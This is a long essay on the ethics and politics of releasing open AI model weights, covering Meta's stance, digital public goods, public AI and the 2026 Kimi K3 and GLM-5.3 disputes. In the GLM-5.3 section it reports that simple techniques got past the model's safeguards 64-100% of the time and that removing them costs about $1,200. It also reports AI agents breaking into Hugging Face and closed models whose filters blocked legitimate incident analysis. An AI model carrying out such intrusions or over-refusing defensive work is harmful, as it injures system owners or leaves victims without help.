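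Openness can even strengthen a large company. Meta created PyTorch, a free set of tools that most AI researchers now use, and can easily adopt what outsiders build with it. In *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, Scott (2026) complains that the companies calling for openness and those calling for caution are heading for the same future.

Zuckerberg's lawyer example illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a landlord and a tenant have the same superintelligent lawyer, but the landlord can pay for 10,000 hours of its work and the tenant for one. If an hour is enough to find the clause that decides the case, the landlord's extra hours don't matter. If the case depends on searching millions of documents, the landlord will probably win. Zuckerberg himself expects computing power to remain scarce, and plans to auction it to people who want more than Meta's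 free service provides. Still, releasing the weights leaves the tenant better off than if only the landlord had the lawyer, even when it does little to limit the landlord's power.

Open release does less for people who cannot program. Kelkar (2026) argues in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot* that the open source movement set out to free computer users but freed developers instead. In the 1970s, AT&T licensed Unix to university laboratories for as little as $150, and the laboratories shared improvements with one another. They could do so because their users were programmers. Today, free software runs much of the internet, but someone who uses a website built on it has no more control over that website than if the code were secret. Kelkar thinks supporters of open-weight models must decide whom they want to free.

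Developers' freedom can help other people indirectly. At least seven companies offered Muse Spark Open on the day Meta released it. If one of them closes the trade union's account, the union can switch to another and keep using the same model. The developer of a closed model may also sell it through several companies, but it chooses those companies and can withdraw the model from all of them. Having several independent suppliers is probably the most important protection that open weights give to ordinary people, who can benefit from it without knowing what weights are.

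Seger also points out that misusing a model takes little more than the weights, whereas many of the benefits of release, such as understanding how developers made the model or building another like it, require the training code and other materials. A company that publishes only the weights therefore creates most of the danger but provides only part of the check on its own power.

### The same model for police and protesters

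A secret police force can download a model as easily as a dissident can, and it has more computing power to run it. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce the ban. A few days later Meta gave American defence agencies permission to use Llama.

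China can train its own models, so Llama probably made little difference to its power. A poorer dictatorship may gain more, since it could not afford to build a model for reading its citizens' messages. Whether release helps or hurts freedom there depends on what the police could already do. If they can buy surveillance software abroad, an open model adds little to what they can do but helps dissidents a lot. If they lacked only the staff to read a million messages a day, the model may make up for that shortage.

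Private attackers are another worry. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones at breaking into computers. A company can refuse to help an attacker with its closed model, but within about half a year the attacker can download an open model that is as good. Lambert, who studies open models and had been less worried, reconsidered his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) after "Black October", when people disclosed a rush of serious flaws in widely used software. But people can now repair the disclosed flaws, and the disclosures do not by themselves show that criminals were using open models.

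Zuckerberg expects defenders to gain more than attackers once everyone has the same tools. An incident in July 2026 offers some evidence for this. AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Hugging Face used an open model to analyse the attack because its questions set off the safety filters of closed models. Letting companies decide which questions are too dangerous can therefore leave victims without help.

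The argument works less well for biology, because a second virus does not cure the first in the way that one lawyer can answer another in court. Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful substances for decades and have rarely done so. He would rather control physical materials than knowledge, and says he would change course if "harmful examples" began to appear, but Meta could not then recall the weights it had already published. In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, objects that Zuckerberg never explains how a balance of power would deal with an engineered pandemic. Newton adds that companies still struggle to constrain their most advanced AI agents even in tests, which he thinks calls for more caution rather than faster and wider release.

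Zuckerberg's aims of stopping criminals and preventing tyranny are also in tension. He wants the police and the army to have more computing power than anyone else, and sometimes better models, so that they can stop criminals. He proposes that laboratories give the government early versions of their models before the public gets them. But he also wants ordinary people to be able to check the government, to prevent tyranny. He could answer that a government can be stronger than any single criminal but weaker than all its citizens together. That may be right in a democracy, but it isn't in Gladstein's examples, because the government treats the protesters as criminals.

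*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 paper by Seger and colleagues, lists decentralised control among the benefits of release but concludes that the risks of some future models may be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. On that view, the danger of concentrated power supports a duty to release that other considerations can outweigh. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes a policy that would fit such a duty. The company, which publishes its own open-weight models, aims to choose the most open option that the evidence supports each time.

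### What Meta's motives can tell us

In Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), Mike Masnick agrees with much of the essay but distrusts Zuckerberg. He points out that Zuckerberg did more than almost anyone to turn an open web into a few closed services, and began warning about concentrated power just as Meta fell behind in AI. Newton lists policies in the essay that would help Meta, such as faster approval for data centres and fewer limits on training data. The Korean news report *저커버그, '폐쇄형' 오픈AI·앤트로픽 정조준* (설, 2026) says Meta turned to closed models after Llama's performance disappointed it, and interprets the return to open models as a way to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies.

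Commercial interest explains both changes more simply than safety does. If Meta had believed in 2024 that open release was necessary to protect people's freedom, a disappointing model would not have been a good reason to stop. Safety may still have played a part. Meta might have needed time to test Muse Spark, and another open-weight model added less danger as other companies released better ones.

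Meta's motives for releasing Llama do not affect whether it owes people its models. Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges children the same price as everyone else because an honest reputation is good for business. He would still have a duty to be honest even if cheating were more profitable, and his customers would be right to complain if he started overcharging them.

Because Meta profits from releasing its models, its example shows that release can be cheap for a company like Meta, but not that every laboratory could afford it. As TIME noted in 2024, free models put financial pressure on Meta's competitors. Meta kept selling advertisements while giving its models away, but OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to theirs and would have much more to lose. Meta's position is also changing now that it offers developers a closed model as a service.

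Meta's change of practice is better evidence about its reliability. A dissident who relies on free models from an advertising company depends on that company's strategy. Meta cannot take back the copy she has, which frees her from one kind of domination, but it alone decides whether she will get a better one.

### Who should prevent the concentration

Even if someone must prevent a few people from controlling AI, that does not mean every laboratory must publish its weights. Suppose five companies already offer open models of about the same ability. A sixth release would add little to anyone's freedom, so the sixth company could reasonably decline. But if all six reason this way about the next generation of models, nobody will publish one. The duty seems to belong to the group, and competitors have no good way to decide which of them should publish.

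Governments can pay for open models themselves, as some already do, or require the largest companies to contribute. They can also break up a company that controls too much of the market for computing, or forbid AI companies to cut off customers for their politics. Seger suggests that requiring costly safety tests for only the most capable models would restrain the largest developers, because smaller ones would not have to pay for them. *Dismantling AI capitalism* goes further and proposes a commons, in which the public would share control of AI. According to Fortune, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, responded to Zuckerberg's essay by calling for a pause led by governments. A pause on building the most powerful systems would prevent anyone from monopolising them, but it would have to bind governments too.

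Seger also distinguishes four things people mean by "democratising" AI: letting more people use it, letting more people build it, sharing the profits, and sharing the decisions about it. Publishing weights mainly helps more people build AI. It can conflict with sharing decisions, because an executive who releases a dangerous model makes an irreversible choice for everyone. When Zuckerberg decides alone that the world should have Meta's weights, he is using the kind of concentrated power he warns about. A public body that had to explain its reasons and hear objections would have a better right to make that choice.

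The obvious objection is that people also need protection from governments. The dissident can hardly ask her own government for a private AI model. On the institutionalist view of human rights, the duty then passes to others who can help, such as foreign governments, universities and companies. A foreign government may lose interest after an election, just as Meta did after Llama 4. She would be safest with models from several countries and several kinds of institution, so that no single election or board decision could cut off her supply.

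## Digital public goods: whether release reaches the people it is owed to

A dissident who runs a free model on her own laptop already has the equipment and skill to use it. A nurse in rural Malawi may have neither, although her patients' needs give her at least as strong a claim to AI's benefits. Publishing a model doesn't help her until someone gets it to her clinic in a form she can use. A UN-backed scheme tries to identify AI systems that could help people like her by certifying them as "digital public goods".

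### What counts as a digital public good

Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) trace the idea of digital public goods in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University study for the Asian Development Bank. In 2019 a UN panel urged governments to share digital tools so that each country would not have to pay for its own. Norway, Sierra Leone, UNICEF and an Indian think tank then set up the Digital Public Goods Alliance to certify such tools. Most are ordinary software, such as DHIS2, a free program that health ministries in more than 70 countries use to manage health data.

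The alliance's standard has nine requirements. A tool must help with the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, such as ending hunger. It needs an open licence, a clear owner and documentation, and it must not depend on a closed component that users cannot replace. Users must be able to get their data out. The tool must also comply with privacy and other laws, follow recognised technical standards and "do no harm by design". The standard is narrower than economists' definition of a public good, which would include a useless program that anyone can copy.

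In September 2024 the UN's members adopted the Global Digital Compact, promising "open artificial intelligence models and open standards that benefit society as a whole" by 2030. The compact is not a treaty and does not require any laboratory to publish a model.

The Digital Public Goods Alliance began accepting AI systems in May 2025, as Mirón Torres (2025) announced in *AI systems as digital public goods*. Developers must publish the training data as well as the weights and code, which is stricter than the Open Source Initiative's definition. This rules out gpt-oss, Llama and DeepSeek's models. In *The Role of Open Data in AI systems as Digital Public Goods*, the alliance defends the rule partly for the sake of consistency, since a laxer one for AI might undermine its work on open data.

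There is also a good practical reason to require that training data be published. Most data for medical AI comes from a few rich places, mainly in the United States and China. If a health ministry in Senegal can see a model's training data, it can check whether the data included patients like its own. But a hospital cannot publish its patients' X-rays, so an excellent program trained on them to diagnose tuberculosis may never qualify as a digital public good.

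According to the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Digital Public Goods Standard*, reviewers consider only a system's core design, not how it works in a particular place. The nurse could therefore learn from a certificate that she may use a system, but not whether it would work in her clinic.

### An assessment with few systems to assess

In 2026 the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPG Registry* listed only three AI systems among 243 certified goods. "Very few" AI systems meet the standard, according to the summary of Stinckwich and colleagues' study, which was published on 25 June 2026 (UN ODET, press release, *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods Report*, 2026). In the study's foreword, the university's rector wrote that the alliance had not recognised any, but the foreword may have been out of date.

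To find out why there were so few, the researchers held a workshop with 25 experts in New York, reviewed policies and academic work, and interviewed 21 specialists from governments, companies, universities and charities. Early in 2026 they surveyed 37 people recruited by email and through professional networks such as LinkedIn. The participants came from rich and poor countries, but they were experts on AI, so the study is better evidence of what specialists think poor countries need than of what people there would choose.

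Survey respondents rated the importance of various features from 1 to 5. Those from countries less prepared for AI gave "free of charge" an average of 4.46, against 3.79 for the others. Respondents from developing countries rated being open source as less important than those from developed countries did, with averages of 4.18 and 4.67. The averages imply that only 13 respondents came from the less prepared countries, so a few different answers could have changed the result. Still, it is plausible that people who struggle to pay for AI care more about its price than its licence.

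In the interviews, specialists named needs that no licence can meet. One government official said AI would be useless to Cambodians if it did not work in Khmer. Others wanted local training, computing power and someone to maintain a system for years after its release. One pointed out that a truly global good has no country to pay for its upkeep. Another feared that officials content with a ready-made system would stop developing their own skills.

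Stinckwich and colleagues recommend more flexibility about data, so that a developer with sensitive records could give approved users controlled access instead of publishing everything. Gimpel and Mirón Torres (2026), who work for the alliance, reply in *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs* that openness should remain a minimum requirement. They admit that this will exclude some useful systems, and they are reviewing the rule, but they want better ways to govern sensitive data before relaxing it.

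Their caution makes sense if the label is meant to guarantee that a country can study and rebuild a system without its developer's help, but less so if it is meant to help a health ministry find a system that works. The alliance could use a separate label for each purpose.

### What the public is owed for its writing

Laboratories train their models on books, websites, photographs and publicly funded research. Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* that this gives the public a claim on the results, because large models could not exist without what the public has written and made. Society already treats knowledge as eventually belonging to everyone, since patents and copyrights expire and public libraries lend books to rich and poor alike. If only people with money can use AI, companies have privatised the benefits of public knowledge.

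This argument needs another premise, because people do not usually owe a share of their work to everyone they learned from. A historian who did her research in a public library, for example, may sell her book. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or has merely wasted the juice. One could similarly ask whether a blogger whose posts make up a hundred-millionth of a model's training data gains any claim to the model.

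But the blogger didn't pour her words away. A company collected them, probably without asking. Nor does the historian's book usually put other authors out of work, as a model might do to the translators it learned from. And although no single blogger matters, there would be no model if all the contributors had refused. It is therefore reasonable to think the public is owed something, but this does not show that it is owed the weights. A laboratory could make a return in several ways:

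| What the laboratory provides | Who gains most | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | People with computers and technical skill | The poorest cannot use them directly |
| A cheap or free service | Anyone online whose language the model handles | The company can withdraw it |
| Royalties | People who have published the most | Most people would receive very little |
| A tax on its profits | Residents of the country that collects it | Other countries may receive nothing |

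Suppose a laboratory makes 10 billion dollars a year and owes half of it in royalties to the people who wrote its training data, in proportion to the number of words each wrote. The blogger would receive 50 dollars. If one word in 10,000 is in Khmer, Cambodia's 17 million people would share 500,000 dollars, or about 3 cents each. Payment by contribution favours countries that already publish a lot. People in poor countries would have a stronger claim if it were based on need, or on the idea that human knowledge is a common inheritance that everyone shares equally.

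Crowcroft and colleagues claim a right to use what models produce, not a right to the weights. This fits their comparison with libraries, which lend books but not the means to print them. Their comparison with patents supports a broader right, because a patent holder must publish the invention and anyone may copy it once the patent expires. A laboratory could likewise sell access to its model for a few years and then publish the weights. By then, the release might add little danger, as with GPT-3, but it would also be worth less, because a model soon loses most of its value, whereas a 20-year-old drug still cures people.

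The best argument that people whose writing trained a model are owed its weights is that they can't remove their words from the model, while a company can end a free service whenever it likes. Alibaba, for example, stopped offering free access to its coding assistant Qwen Code in April 2026. If the public's contribution is permanent, its reward should arguably be permanent too. But a company could guarantee lasting access without publishing the weights, either by signing a binding contract or by leaving a copy with a public body that would run the model if the company stopped. The argument from contribution therefore supports a secure right to use AI, and supports release only where nothing else would secure that right.

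A right to use AI is also a claim on scarce chips and electricity, and publishing a model's weights would not settle how to share the chips. Crowcroft and colleagues call the right "intergenerational" because they worry that unlimited use today would consume energy that future people need. One method they suggest for sharing computing is max-min fairness, which makes the smallest share as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. If three people want 10, 40 and 80 hours of computing and only 100 are available, the first two get everything they want and the third gets 50, whereas in an auction the first might get nothing.

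Communities can also set terms before they hand over new data. Stinckwich and colleagues describe the NOODL and Esethu licences, which can require users to share benefits with the community that supplied the data, or set different terms for users in rich and poor countries. These licences resemble the contracts that developing countries want in return for virus samples. However, the alliance recognises datasets only if their licences are fully open, so a community that asks for something in return for recordings of its language may have to give up the label.

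### What it costs to use a free model

Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish releasing a model from giving people access to it. Access depends on whether people can afford the computers, whether they have the skill to run the model or an interface that requires none, and whether the model is useful to them. Meta lists eight languages for Llama 3.1, including English, Hindi and Thai, while DeepSeek v3 is said to handle dozens, including Amharic, Khmer and Swahili. Both have open weights, but a teacher who speaks only Khmer can expect little from Llama. Solaiman and colleagues also warn that making a model easier to use may help criminals too.

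Hardware is often the first obstacle. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, which fill 816 gigabytes when stored at one byte each. Running a model typically takes about a fifth more memory, for a total of roughly 980 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so the model needs at least seven of them, and servers usually come with eight. At the early 2025 price of about 32,000 dollars each, eight chips cost about 256,000 dollars, excluding the rest of the server, electricity and staff. Solaiman and colleagues give the same figure for DeepSeek v3. A pair of Apple desktops can also run Muse Spark Open, but they would serve only a few people at a time.

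Now suppose a teacher training college in Malawi has 2,000 students. Models measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each month, each student sends the model 500,000 tokens, including chapters of textbooks, and gets 100,000 back. If the college paid for a service instead of buying chips, its annual bill at early 2025 prices would be:

| Model | Weights | Price per million tokens sent | Price per million received | College's annual bill |
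|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3 | Open | $0.27 | $1.10 | $5,880 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | $3 | $15 | $72,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | $5 | $16 | $98,400 |
| GPT-4 | Closed | $10 | $30 | $192,000 |

For the price of eight chips, the college could use DeepSeek's service for more than 40 years. These prices are nearly two years old, but they would have to change a great deal before a college of this size saved money by buying its own chips. If the chips lasted five years, buying them would break even at about 17,000 students, ignoring the cost of power and staff. It might therefore make sense for a ministry of education to run a model for the whole country, even though it would not for a single college.

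Open weights let another company undercut a supplier that charges too much, though they do not guarantee a low price, since Llama cost more than Claude. A smaller model may also be good enough. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 runs on a personal computer, and the alliance favours small, local models like it because they are cheaper and easier to check.

### Public AI

Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of *If open source is to win, it must go public*, compare open models to a library with so many books that readers must hire a private guide to find one. The books are free, but only people who can pay for a guide get to read them. Tan and colleagues want governments and other public institutions to provide the guide. They call this "public AI", and it has four parts:

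- public money for running and adapting models as well as training them
- access for everyone, including people outside large technology companies
- institutions that answer to the public for the models they host
- commitments from private companies on openness, safety and community control.

The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit, offers free access to Apertus, a Swiss public model, using computing donated from several countries. SEA-HELM, a set of tests developed with AI Singapore, measures how well models handle Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. A government that could not afford to build a model could use such tests to choose one.

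Building competitive public AI models has proved difficult in Europe. Several countries used public computers to train models in their own languages, which left each model with too little computing power to compete with the best. Twenty institutions have since joined a project called OpenEuroLLM, which has more than 10 million hours of chip time. Tan and colleagues concede that Europe's public models are still unremarkable compared with those of companies such as DeepSeek.

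One objection is that companies already host open models cheaply, as the college in Malawi would find. Tan and colleagues reply that a company can change its terms or leave the market. But donors can also stop donating computing, and governments can cut budgets, so public AI would be more secure than a company's free offer only if it had reliable funding. Another objection is that governments manage technology badly. Tan and colleagues point to successes such as GPS and the physics laboratory CERN, and suggest that public money could also support non-profit organisations.

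A bigger problem for the nurse is that nearly all their examples are in rich countries, and Malawi has no spare supercomputer she could use. Stinckwich and colleagues therefore want development banks and donors to help pay for computing in poorer countries. They also recommend funding local-language data and centres where local experts can test AI systems. Funders would ask for regular reports on the people each system reached and the harm it did, instead of relying on its certificate.

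### Evidence from poorer countries

There is little evidence so far about how many people in poor countries benefit from published AI models. Stinckwich and colleagues' interviewees mentioned projects that quickly added local languages to AI systems in Lesotho and Indonesia, and MapBiomas, which shares AI tools for mapping biodiversity. These examples show that people can adapt open tools to local needs, but Stinckwich and colleagues do not report how many people used them.

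The available download counts are little help because they don't show where the downloads came from or whether anyone used the model afterwards. They do suggest that the most open model is not necessarily the one most people choose. According to Tan and colleagues, in January 2026 people were downloading a small version of Llama 3.1 from Hugging Face about 6 million times a month, compared with 170,000 for a similar-sized Olmo model, which is more open.

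DHIS2 provides better evidence that free software can reach poor countries, though it is not an AI model. The University of Oslo has coordinated its development for decades, and groups in Africa and Asia train the people who run it. This training matters because, as with mRNA vaccines, legal permission is of little use without know-how. But as DHIS2 spread to more countries, it became harder to fit to any one place's needs, and foreign donors' priorities could drown out those of remote communities.

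### What rich countries owe poor ones

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues that justice should concern what people can do, not only the goods they have. A bicycle helps its owner travel only if she can ride it. By this standard, a rich country does little for the nurse by publishing a model that she cannot run and that does not work in Chichewa, the most widely spoken language in Malawi.

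Philosophers disagree about how far duties between countries extend. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), John Rawls says richer societies must help poorer ones only until they can support decent institutions of their own. He doubts that money alone is usually enough. Charles Beitz and other cosmopolitans think principles of fair distribution apply across borders, so the duty could continue as long as birthplace has a large effect on people's prospects. Rawls's view supports training poorer countries' engineers and helping their health ministries judge AI systems, but not necessarily sharing each new model with them. Cosmopolitans would want poorer countries to have both this help and the models.

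Capacity-building without release can leave a country dependent on others. If Malawi trained its nurses to use one American company's service, the company could raise its price, or the American government could order it to stop providing the service. Release protects against this even if Malawi never runs a model itself, because companies in India or Brazil could run the model and sell the service to Malawi, much as Indian manufacturers supplied Africa with HIV drugs. This is probably the main way publishing a large model would help the poorest countries. The case for release is different within rich countries, where people can more easily demand protection from their own governments.

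Justice between countries therefore supports both release and capacity-building, but it gives less support to releasing dangerous models. People in Malawi are also among the third parties such models could harm. A criminal who has downloaded a powerful model may find a hospital there an easy target if it has old software and no security staff. A clinic, like the dissident, may also not need the most powerful model.

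Releasing weights and building capacity do not usually compete for the same money. Release may cost a laboratory sales, while governments and donors pay most of the cost of training engineers. A laboratory therefore cannot justify withholding a safe model merely because poor countries also need engineers, and free weights alone do not excuse a government from training them. But a donor who can pay for only one thing should usually start with people and local-language data. This year's weights will soon be out of date, but a Malawian engineer and a good collection of Chichewa text will still be useful with whichever company's model replaces them.

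## Kimi K3: the 2026 dispute over releasing models near the frontier

DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, would have been the cheapest option for the college in Malawi. In July 2026 another Chinese model, Kimi K3, was cheap and nearly as capable as the best American systems, and anyone could download it. American officials talked about restricting such models, and hundreds of companies objected. The officials and companies disagreed about how close to the frontier an open release should come.

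### Kimi K3 and the industry letter

Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, unveiled K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. Fortune (2026) called K3 the largest open-weight language model available. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters, and that Moonshot also released a technical report and three of its tools for training models. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). If running the model takes a fifth more memory than that, a user needs at least 14 Nvidia H200 chips, which would have cost about 450,000 dollars at early 2025 prices. Few people own such a machine, though many could rent one.

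The Trump administration considered several responses. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) mentions sanctions against Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research through "distillation", or training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Some officials also reportedly considered barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

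On 24 July a group of companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights. NVIDIA's copy has 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft's copy (2026) gives more than 270 for the following day. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but joined over the weekend, which left Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that had not signed. OpenAI's signature was a surprise, because on 22 July a news site had run a story headlined *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

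Most of the signatories' arguments resemble Zuckerberg's: open weights lower costs, strengthen competition, leave customers in control of their data and let outsiders look for faults. They add that a country that relies on a few closed models is vulnerable if one becomes unavailable. Export controls had just forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks that summer, after the company's dispute with the White House over a security flaw, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). No one could have taken downloaded copies of K3 offline in the same way.

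The signatories admit that a developer loses control of its weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" instead of a ban. That rule is sensible for a product the maker can recall, but a developer cannot recall released weights.

The signatories argue that releasing a model's weights is permitted and good, but nothing in their letter implies that a laboratory is obliged to release them. Google and OpenAI could therefore sign it and still keep their best models closed.

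### Amodei's statement

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered in a statement the company published on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good", since they cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them. He also thought that banning American businesses from using them would not achieve its purpose, because a criminal or a hostile army would ignore the ban.

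Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for conquest or repression. Whether that government publishes the weights makes no difference to this danger. The worst model might be one that China trained in secret for its army. His second fear is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the AI itself will have dangerous aims. He thinks open weights may be riskier in this respect because developers can't monitor or withdraw them.

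He proposes three measures:

- keep advanced chips and the machines that make them out of China
- stop distillation on an industrial scale
- require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Weaker models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt from the tests. Amodei says the testing would have to be global to work. He hopes China would agree at least on biological weapons, since an epidemic would threaten China too.

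Amodei accepts what the signatories say about access and competition, but he doubts that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. He wants tests to settle such questions case by case. This fits a pro tanto duty to release fairly well, because nobody has to decide in advance whether models should be open. But he does not say what test result should stop a release. If a model failed whenever a user could remove its safeguards and then do serious damage, every capable open model might fail while closed models with the same abilities passed, which would come close to the ban he rejects. If the limit were very high, the tests would change little.

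### Who stood to gain

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public after investors valued it at $965 billion in May. Amodei conceded that a ban would protect Anthropic from competition but denied that this was ever his aim. Opposing the ban therefore meant giving up a commercial advantage. But the measures he supports would also help Anthropic, since Chinese rivals would fall further behind if they had fewer chips and could not use distillation.

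The other side had as much at stake. Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang led the campaign for the letter, sells chips to people who run open models, whoever made them, and would lose sales under Amodei's chip controls. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run open models. A strong free model brings a Chinese laboratory attention from customers and investors. Z.AI, a Chinese company, listed its shares in Hong Kong in January. KrASIA reported that by late June they had risen more than 2,000 per cent, helped by interest in the company's open-weight model GLM-5.2.

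Since nearly everyone in the dispute had money in it, pointing out an opponent's motives settled nothing. Z.AI's next model provided better evidence.

### GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It held the weights back for about two weeks for security checks, and at first limited the most sensitive hacking functions to selected partners and verified users. Baptista and Chen reported Z.AI's own comparison with Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues published Anthropic's tests on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and Vonk sets out the figures in *Open weights, no brakes* (2026). The security company Irregular ran a third set of tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

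| Task | Tester | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find flaws in code and confirm them | Z.AI | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Turn known flaws into attacks, with credit for partial progress | Z.AI | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Complete an attack on the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Take full control of open source programs | Anthropic | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% |
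| Carry out attacks with several stages | Irregular | 3 of 13 scenarios | Best result from an open model |

The second and third rows come from the same benchmark, ExploitBench. K3 scored 32 per cent on it when the American and British governments tested the model in July, according to NIST, the US standards agency. But according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, K3 did not reach the last and most serious step, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models with their safeguards off reached it on an average of 20. Two months later, Anthropic found that an open-weight model completed such attacks in about one attempt in eight.

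An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 work on a copy of a popular browser for a day, and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and built a web page that exploited them together and could read files on a visitor's computer.

Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with safeguards. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards altogether at about 1,200 dollars. In tests by the non-profit SaferAI, its predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused none of the risky tasks in hacking and biology, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that the testers could not finish, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

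Both Anthropic and Z.AI might overstate GLM-5.3's hacking abilities. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and had a reason to make the model look dangerous, while Z.AI had a reason to make it look capable. But two testers with less at stake also found it capable. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation rated it the most capable open-weight model at hacking, and Irregular had not recorded a better result from any openly available model, though it found that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

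### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Z.AI scored GLM-5.3 as equal to Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind it at exploiting them. This gap somewhat favours defenders, because a company can fix a flaw without building an attack, although security teams often build one to see how serious the flaw is.

Joshua Saxe, who used to test the hacking abilities of Meta's models, told ChinaTalk that AI had so far helped defenders more than attackers, partly by letting them fix large numbers of flaws. AI also helped Hugging Face, which used an open model to investigate the July break-in. Z.AI argues that smaller defenders, who will never be on Anthropic's list of vetted organisations, need a model like GLM-5.3.

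Nathan Lambert pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, though its weights had been out for more than a month, as Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3*. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but victims seldom learn what software an attacker used, and a competent spy agency would need more than a month to prepare an attack and would keep it secret. Lambert became less confident after more flaws were disclosed later in October. Saxe expects governments to train models such as GLM and Kimi further into "billion-dollar cyber weapons".

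Whether defenders gain from an open model depends heavily on how quickly they install repairs. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same program, and its maker uses an open model to find a serious flaw and publishes a repair. That day, 700 hospitals install it, but the other 300, which have no security staff, take three months. Attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what the maker changed. If the model cuts the time they need to turn that into a working attack from a month to a day, the 300 hospitals are exposed for nearly three months instead of two. Releasing the model has then made the 700 safer, because their software has one fewer flaw, and the 300 less safe.

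The word "defenders" is therefore too broad, because a large software company can gain from the same release that harms a rural clinic, which had no say in it. This is a reason to give the makers of important software early access to a new model and to help clinics with their repairs in the meantime, but it does not justify keeping the model from small defenders forever, since attackers will eventually get something similar.

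Biology is as hard a case for the signatories as it was for Zuckerberg. Amodei thinks that if a model helped someone spread a new virus, making and distributing a vaccine would take years, even with an effort like the American COVID-19 vaccine programme.

### If others will release a similar model anyway

The usual way to assess an open release is to estimate its marginal risk. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out this method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst first names a specific threat, such as fraudulent emails, and asks how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences, such as spam filters, cope. Then she looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, asks how easily people could defend themselves against the extra danger, and states her assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that research at the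 time was not good enough to say how much open models added to most threats.

In 2026 many people compared new releases with models that did not yet exist. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and its four closest intelligence partners no longer believed anyone could keep advanced AI hacking abilities from malicious people. The gap between closed and open models was short. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on narrow hacking tasks as a closed Claude model from February. GLM-5.3 then came out less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

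Suppose releasing a model leads to crimes costing 100 million dollars a month. If an equally capable open model will appear in six months anyway, the laboratory's release causes at most 600 million dollars of extra harm, however long the crimes go on. The laboratory might reasonably think the benefits of release are worth that.

Now suppose five laboratories will finish equally capable models, one every six months. Six months after the fifth, defenders will have repaired the weaknesses that all these models exploit. If no laboratory publishes, there is no harm. But the first publishes because the second soon will, the second because the third soon will, and so on. The crimes continue for 30 months and cost 3 billion dollars. Each laboratory was right that it brought the harm forward by only six months, but together they caused all of it.

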